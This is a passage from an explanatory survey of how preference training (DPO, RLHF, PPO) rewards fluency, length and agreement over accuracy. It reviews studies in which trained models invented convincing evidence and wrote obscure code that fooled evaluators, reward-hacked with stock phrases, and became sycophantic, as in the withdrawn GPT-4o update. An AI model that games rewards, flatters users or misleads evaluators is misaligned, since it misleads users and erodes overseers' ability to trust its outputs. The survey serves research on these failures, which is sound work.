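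They also propose a method for developers who have no clean labels. It translates the prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the same preference for both wordings. With randomly flipped labels, they report gains on TL;DR and HH-RLHF, mostly at medium and high noise rates. But a model that always favours the more fluent answer would favour it under either wording, so this check cannot reveal the bias.

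A model doesn't learn each pair in isolation, so reliable labels on some questions might help it overcome wrong labels on others. If labellers are reliable about simple arithmetic, for example, the model might learn what a correct answer looks like and apply this to questions about winter. Flipping-aware DPO similarly uses reliable pairs to identify unreliable ones. This can work, but it assumes that correctness generalises across those questions more readily than fluency does. The labels aren't enough to confirm this, especially if the correct answers in the reliable pairs also tend to be fluent.

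A small number of trusted labels can reveal a bias of this size. If labellers choose the wrong answer in 60% of pairs that set a fluent wrong answer against a plain right one, a developer who checks 100 such pairs can estimate the error rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. The developer could then reweight or remove pairs of that kind. Finding these pairs is harder, because someone first has to suspect that fluency is misleading the labellers and know enough to recognise the wrong answers.

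## Why do fluent answers win comparisons?

A labeller needs time and knowledge to check whether an answer is true, but can see its style at once. Even one who knows no astronomy can tell that one answer to an astronomy question is longer and more detailed than another. If length and detail sway enough labels, DPO will train the model to write longer, more detailed answers.

A fluency-based reward is any training signal that favours answers for reading well or convincingly. A developer can create one deliberately, for example by adding a readability score to the reward. More often it arises by accident, because length, confident wording, formatting or polish influences the people or models that supply the labels. DPO does not distinguish between deliberate and accidental fluency rewards.

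### What sways people

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of model answers and asked crowdworkers to look for errors. They used a hidden instruction to tell the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

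| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the true error rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. But the gap for assertive answers is too large for the small sample to explain. In a separate test, other workers rated answers overall out of five. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

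Length has a similar effect on trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

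People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and answers with long explanations most. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

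The advice people like best may also differ from the advice that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims true or false, with optional advice written in eight styles. Participants clearly preferred "alternative framing", which surrounds the relevant fact with tangential context. Their accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points after this advice, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). It rose by about 22 points after step-by-step explanations, which ranked near the middle in preference. Participants learned after every claim whether they had been right, so they had some chance to notice which advice was helping. Their confidence rose with every style, including one that consisted of questions and did not improve accuracy.

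This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each style appeared with only five claims, always the same ones, so the claims may explain some of the difference. The 10-point gain narrowly missed significance, so the favourite advice may still have helped. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no sign that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

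A labeller comparing two answers has the same difficulty as the participants in these experiments, and often less time, although none of the experiments collected labels for DPO.

### What sways reward models and LLM judges

Reward models are easier to test, because a researcher can change one phrase in a text and score it again. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) with the phrase "rather than", which is seven times as common in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They took 424 sentences containing the phrase and made two more versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one that replaced it with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Four open reward models scored all three versions. The table shows how much each clause added to the score of the shortened sentence.

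| Reward model | Replacement clause | Original "rather than" clause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.33 | 2.46 |

The replacement clause produced between 54% and 70% of the original's gain in reward, so a large part of the gain came from having more text. The "rather than" clause raised the reward more than the replacement did with every model, and differences in sentiment didn't explain the gap. The replacement clause has a different meaning, so the test doesn't hold content perfectly fixed. But for three of the four models, the "rather than" clause raised the reward most in sentences where one of the human annotators found it annoying, which makes it less likely that the models were rewarding good writing.

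Even a small bonus for style matters if a reward model labels DPO pairs, because the answer with the higher score is always labelled as preferred. With the smallest model, the original clause scored 0.26 more than its replacement. If two answers were otherwise equal, a human labeller who followed the Bradley-Terry model with that bonus would choose the favoured answer 56% of the time, while a reward model would choose it every time. With the reward model's labels, the ideal DPO margin for such pairs would be infinite.

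The evidence on LLM judges is less direct. Zamaraeva and colleagues also studied which answers won in four preference datasets, adjusting for length. Answers containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning in two datasets with human labels and 9% higher odds in one labelled by GPT-4o, with no difference in one labelled by GPT-4. "Not only ... but" was associated with winning in all four. These are correlations, and answers with such phrases may be better in other ways, but they don't suggest that people are harder to sway than LLM judges. On length, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers.

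### How a small tilt grows

A weak preference for a style in the labels can make the model much more likely to produce that style. If labellers pick the favoured answer only 55% of the time, the reward difference under Bradley-Terry is about 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies an answer's odds by exp(reward difference / β), so at a β of 0.1 this difference multiplies them by 7.4. The table shows the multiplier for some other preferences.

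| Share of labels for the fluent answer | Reward difference | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 58 | 3,300 |

Multiplying the odds of the favoured style by 7.4 would raise its share of answers from 10% in the reference model to 45%, or from 50% to 88%.

There is a convenient approximation for small tilts. If the pairs come from the reference model, training changes the average amount of a feature in the model's answers by roughly

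(average in chosen answers − average in rejected answers) / β

Suppose 52% of chosen answers and 50% of rejected answers contain a bulleted list. With beta at 0.1, the share of the model's answers that contain a list would rise by about 20 percentage points. A developer looking at the dataset could easily dismiss the two-point gap.

Real training can fall short of this. At a beta of 0.1, the 9% increase in odds that Zamaraeva and colleagues found in the Tülu 3 dataset's GPT-4o labels would make the odds of using "rather than" 2.4 times as high. But when they asked Tülu 3 8B to write research papers, they found no sign that DPO had increased its use of the phrase. In papers based on titles and abstracts from 2026, the rate fell from 0.44 per 1,000 words after SFT to 0.22 after DPO, while in those based on 2019 papers, it rose from 0.04 to 0.09. These rates come from few occurrences, and a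 habit that DPO teaches on chat prompts may not carry over to research papers.

Longer training against a reward model has produced clearer cases. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several newly generated answers to the same prompt. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories. The reward model's scores kept rising in both tasks, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The counselling reward model had learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists, who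 presumably did not favour replies that began with "Okay".

### Length in DPO

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature in DPO. Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit TL;DR summaries. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of beta made them longer still.

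The approximation above predicts growth of this order. Dividing the 3.9-token gap in HH-RLHF by beta gives an increase of 8 tokens at a beta of 0.5, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05, and the last would double the average length. These figures are rough, because the reference model didn't write the answers in HH-RLHF. Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation, in which the model extends a preference for length to answers so long that they were rare in training. Both explanations may be right, but by this calculation ordinary amplification could account for much of the growth.

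Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a charge of α per token from the reward in DPO's original objective. Repeating the derivation with this charge gives

loss = −log σ(m + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where m is the usual reward margin. If the chosen answer is longer, the extra term lowers the loss in advance, so the pair has less effect on training. If the chosen answer is shorter, the pair has more effect.

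Suppose the orbit answer is 30 tokens longer than the tilt answer and gets 60% of the labels. Ordinary DPO has an ideal margin of 0.41 in favour of the orbit answer. With α at 0.01, a value that Park and colleagues used for HH-RLHF, the margin falls to 0.11. The model still moves towards the wrong answer, but with β at 0.1 the odds of that answer grow by a factor of 2.9 instead of 58. With α at 0.05, one of the values for TL;DR, the model moves towards the tilt answer, but only because that answer is shorter. The same length penalty would also move the model away from a correct answer that was 30 tokens longer and had 80% of the labels.

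With the length penalty, the models' answers were only slightly longer than those of the SFT model. GPT-4 compared them with the datasets' preferred answers, and the win rate rose a little on HH-RLHF and fell a little on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit is clearer when models whose answers have the same average length are compared. Models with the penalty and a small beta wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO with beta at 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. The penalty therefore let the models learn more from the labels without writing longer answers.

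*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds a further cause in the DPO loss. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can influence the margin more than a short one. The paper's method, LD-DPO, reduces the effect of length by changing how the loss computes these probabilities. It made outputs 10 to 40% shorter and improved performance, especially on reasoning.

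### Agreement with the user

The same amplification can apply to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training should increase it. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Under the optimal policy, that share changes by

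p(1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Here β is DPO's β, whereas Shapira and colleagues use the symbol for its inverse. Sycophancy increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so moderate rewards have the most effect on questions where it sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

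The condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards when beta is large, but the few highest-scoring answers can decide the outcome when it is small. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. With beta at 2, M_agree is 1.65 and M_correct is 1.35, so agreement increases. With beta at 0.5, the values are 7.4 and 41, and the model shifts towards the rare, high-reward corrections. A small beta can instead favour agreement if a few of the agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

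Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement back to the labels. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are positive on average. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%, agreement wins 54% of the time, but its average reward is lower because the tenth answer loses so heavily. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, as chat services often arrange, since that person may share the misconception.

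Researchers measured rewards on factual questions to which they had added a user's doubt or mistaken guess. One example asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on the rest, but that large minority of prompts would still push a model towards agreeing with a mistake.

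Some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for style. The instruction to agree could also have made the answers more encouraging or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Their measurement therefore can't separate a reward for agreement from rewards for confidence and polish.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection. An SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores without any training. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so the result shows that the tilt carries over between models. It is less surprising that selecting for a reward produces more of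 what the reward favours. A version of the SFT model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but the experiments didn't include DPO.

### When style is part of the quality

Clear, detailed answers are often better, so a developer who removed all influence of style from the reward would also stop rewarding some aspects of quality. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, step-by-step explanations, which are longer than a bare statement of fact, were among the most helpful advice. In the sample that Hosking and colleagues checked, answers in complex language had fewer factual errors than those in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%). Cautious answers in the sample had even fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

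Confident wording can also be useful if it reflects what the model knows. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, pairing "I am not sure" with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. People's trust then followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training a model to sound equally tentative about everything would remove these cues.

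Penalties for particular phrases have a different weakness, because the model can switch to another phrase that serves the same purpose. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had one of OpenAI's models revise its own papers, it used "rather than" less often but the pattern "X, not Y" more often. Baldo and colleagues tried to keep up with such changes by using a second language model during training. It read sampled answers and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. They kept the reward model because it can capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules. With the penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone.

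Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. The resulting policy is the closest to the original optimal policy of all those that meet this condition. The derivation behind Park and colleagues' length penalty also works for other penalties, so a developer could add this one to the DPO loss. But the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it in training.

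For style more generally, a developer could write the same content in two styles, measure the difference in reward and subtract only that difference. This would still remove some deserved credit, because a clear explanation can be more useful than a muddled one with the same facts. Sabouri and colleagues' test comes closer to separating useful clarity from polish, because it measures whether people judge a claim more accurately after reading the advice, but it only works for claims already known to be true or false.

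## Does training for approval make models more convincing but no more accurate?

A model trained on people's choices could get better at winning their approval without getting better at the task. To show this, a researcher has to measure how often people accept the model's answers and how often those answers are right, both before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with paid evaluators in a widely cited experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained their models with PPO rather than DPO, and critics later found serious problems in part of the set-up.

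### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that passes every test. Human judgement is whether a person with limited time accepts the answer. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, used because having people judge every answer during training would cost too much. They hypothesised that this stand-in has the same weaknesses as human judgement, so a model that learns to exploit it will also fool people, even though PPO uses only the training reward.

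The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and argued for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

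For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The results of this two-test check had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two humans and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

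The starting models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both after SFT on example solutions. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the full passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator put the chance that it was correct above 50%.

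| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | False positive rate, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programs. The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the rise does not come from the two models failing on different questions.

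Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result either. They also didn't put in less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### How the trained models misled people

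Both reading models invented evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original model also contradicted itself, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After PPO, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

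The trained programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

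The researchers also tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier detector of this kind had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Theirs did little better than guessing on the PPO model, possibly because a model that doesn't know its program is wrong has no hidden intention to detect.

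### The control run

If the training reward caused the problem, a better reward should remove it. Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with true correctness as the reward and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

Evaluators judging programs became more confident and better calibrated, but those on the reading task often chose "unsure" because the reward did not favour better explanations. A model can therefore become more accurate without people noticing, which is a problem for developers who measure progress by approval.

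The control run shows that the PPO code could improve accuracy when the reward depended on it, but not that the imperfect rewards resembled those an ordinary developer would use. Critics later attacked the experiment on this point.

### What the critics found in the code

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment, reran the reading task with the general reward model and reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR blog track. At first they got the same pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original SFT model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

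The likely cause was the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and in 86 to 88% of cases its answer was no. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story.

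The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether it had. This meant that training could reward little besides a plausible argument.

Fluri and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. This required a longer context window, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original prompt had asked for the answer first. During PPO, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% along with the training reward.

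In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and hid the story from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even without that access, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have stopped the fall, and the critics did not test which. This fits poorly with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

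Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than it needs to be, because it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. The main finding of Wen and colleagues was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A run that stayed at chance while its reward rose would match that finding but wouldn't count as reward hacking under the stricter definition. The repaired prompts fixed the truncation, but they also showed the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word. This added factual check removed one of the tricks the original model had used.

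The critics found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. The critics did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what survives

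Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately, to imitate a person who doesn't have time to check a long text. They added that earlier experiments had also used judges without access to the story, that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Fluri and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these limits. They also point out that the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a debate between two models and a tool that verified quotations.

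The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so even the human evaluators, with three minutes each, could only skim it. Labellers who compare answers about long documents can often only skim them too. The reply is much weaker on the shortened stories, because hiding the story from the model takes away its main honest way of earning a reward rather than imitating a weak supervisor.

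Correctness improved in the control run, so if that run used the same shortened stories, they can't have made improvement impossible. But they would still have made it much easier to earn a high reward by being persuasive than by being accurate.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found changes its finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. They also reran only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model was missing the same information, so that result is probably no more reliable than the one they reran, but the criticism weakens the programming result least.

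The claim that the experiment used a standard RLHF pipeline, and so shows what ordinary training does by default, has not held up. The experiment seems to support a narrower conclusion, that training for approval can teach a model to persuade when it has little chance of being right and the judge can't tell the difference. When the model and the judge both had the story, training improved accuracy. It is unclear how often real training resembles the first case, but it should do so more often when questions are hard and judges are hurried.

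The result does not apply directly to DPO. PPO trains on new arguments that the model writes, so the model can discover a trick that nobody put into the data. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so the model can learn a trick only if the labels favour it or something related to it. The labels may well do so if the labeller can't check the answers.

### DPO and truthfulness benchmarks

Most of the evidence on DPO itself comes from benchmarks and LLM judges, not from human evaluators who might be misled. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) compared models at three stages of training: pretrained, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO. It used three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B, with about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. SFT trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, and PPO and DPO each started from the same SFT model.

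Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. The fall is relative, so a model that had scored 24% would drop to 18%. SFT caused most of it, so anyone comparing only the first and last models would have wrongly blamed the later DPO or PPO training.

SFT was also the main cause of a rise in agreement with stereotypes, from fewer than 40% of stereotyped statements before training to more than 80% afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data had made the models more inclined to agree with users. If so, SFT on the chosen answers can pass on labellers' preferences and make a model more agreeable before DPO begins.

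*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence against DPO. It reports that standard DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 47.2%, while the model scored 58.5% when trained with a variant of DPO that takes factual errors into account. Sampling error on a test of this size is less than two points per score, so the 11-point gap is not due to chance.

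But DPO raised the score by at least nine points in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which used labels from a reward model. These opposite results make it hard to argue that the DPO loss itself makes models less truthful. The preference data is a more likely explanation, although the models and training settings also differed.

*TrueBrief* (2026) used DPO to make small models' summaries more faithful to their sources, and found that the result depended heavily on the quality of the preference pairs. The best data included both claims that contradicted the source and claims it did not support. Faithfulness fell when the researchers injected far more hallucinations.

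### A comparison in which DPO did well

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several training methods and concluded that DPO and KTO were the most factually robust on unfamiliar prompts. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. All the methods started from the same SFT version of Llama-7B and used a mix of ordinary instructions and safety data.

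For the first three test sets below, the score is the percentage of answers that an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B, considered at least as factual as a reference answer. For the Reddit summaries, the score is the percentage that passed a separate classifier's check for unsupported claims. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and the low setting was 0.1 and the high one 1.0.

| Test set | SFT, low | DPO, low | KTO, low | SFT, high | DPO, high | KTO, high |
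|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, similar to the training prompts | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 79.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| Harder, multi-step instructions | 75.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

DPO scored higher than SFT in seven of the eight comparisons. The gain was largest for the multi-step instructions. At low temperature, the gain was within sampling error on AlpacaEval and disappeared on the summaries.

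The judge may not have measured accuracy alone. Its definition of factuality included completeness, which favours longer answers, and DPO made the answers longer. On AlpacaEval at high temperature, the share of answers at least as concise as the reference fell from 48.7% after SFT to 25.6% after DPO. The judge agreed with human annotators on factuality 77.6% of the time. In one worked example in its prompt, a confident and apparently invented history of the word "dish" is rated more factual than a shorter, more careful answer. A judge that favours length or confidence would be biased towards DPO here.

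The classifier used for the summaries is less exposed to this problem because it checks claims against a source text. DPO's results are also weakest on this classifier, with a gain only at high temperature. This could mean that DPO made the model's answers less sensitive to random sampling, which would be useful but is different from adding to the model's knowledge.

The study is poor evidence that DPO makes models more factual than PPO does, because its results for PPO are inconsistent. One table gives PPO a factuality score of 58.9% on AlpacaEval at low temperature, while another gives an error rate that implies 65.7%. If the second figure is right, PPO is ahead of DPO and level with KTO. The study is still decent evidence that DPO needn't make a model less factual than SFT does.

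### Persuasive and authoritative preference data

In a Stanford course report, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) tested what happens when the chosen answers in DPO have an exaggerated style. They took the prompts and rejected answers from UltraFeedback and used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to write new chosen answers in a persuasive, authoritative or sycophantic tone. They then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on the data for each tone.

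The models clearly adopted the intended styles. The persuasive model answered a technical question with "Trust me, it's the best solution" and claimed to have done the task countless times. The sycophantic model often praised the user instead of answering.

The report's "accuracy" figure falls from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30 after training on authoritative answers. This figure is the share of the other five models that a model beat, averaged over several benchmarks, and not its accuracy, so a tiny difference in a benchmark score can change it a great deal. The appendix has the actual scores, which give the following averages over the five benchmarks.

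| Model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before SFT | 48.6% |
| After SFT | 51.4% |
| DPO on the original UltraFeedback | 49.4% |
| DPO on persuasive answers | 51.2% |
| DPO on authoritative answers | 48.8% |
| DPO on sycophantic answers | 49.0% |

The collapse shrinks to a loss of less than three points. The persuasive model's average score barely fell, though its scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

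These small differences are hard to interpret. The styled models trained for only 100 steps with beta at 0.0075, while the ordinary DPO model trained for two passes through its data with beta at 0.1. The new chosen answers also came from a different model than the originals, so their content may have changed along with their tone. There is also no sign that the persuasive model was more convincing. On 50 prompts, a reward model preferred its answers to those of the untrained model only 40% of the time, compared with 82% for the SFT model, and no people judged them. The project is a useful warning against reading relative scores as accuracies, but it provides very little evidence on whether DPO raises approval without raising accuracy.

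### Knowing the truth and reporting it

Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA also don't show that a model may pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still make a false claim when it writes freely to please somebody. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured this gap directly. The researchers gave a model information that was positive, negative or left the truth unknown, and recorded what the model then claimed. They measured association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other.

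The association between the information and the model's claims fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards. Multiple-choice questions about the model's beliefs suggested that it had mostly become less likely to report the facts, and that its knowledge of them had declined less. The paper attributes the change to training for immediate user satisfaction.

The result concerns RLHF, so it isn't specific evidence about DPO. But it suggests that a stable benchmark score would be weak evidence that a model trained with either method has stayed honest. To find out whether preference training has made a model less honest, developers should compare what it claims in conversation with the information it was given, as well as testing what it knows.

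### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released, then withdrew, an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, using several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

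The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

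Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

The A/B tests were unlikely to settle the question because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a training reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward agreement, a model trained to please them should do well on such a test whether or not it has improved. Developers who train with DPO on user preferences and then measure success by win rates have the same problem.

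The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The case is good evidence that a model can win users' approval while getting worse by its developer's standards, even at a company that runs many evaluations. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because OpenAI published no before-and-after measurements of factual errors. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

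OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

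## What happens to accuracy when persuasion is the reward?

The GPT-4o update and the experiment by Wen and colleagues both rewarded a stand-in for people's approval. Other researchers have rewarded persuasion itself, by measuring how far a model shifts someone's opinion and then selecting or training for bigger shifts. The accuracy of the model's claims has mostly fallen when it argues alone, but when two models argue against each other in front of a judge, the judge's accuracy has sometimes risen.

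### Picking the most persuasive reply

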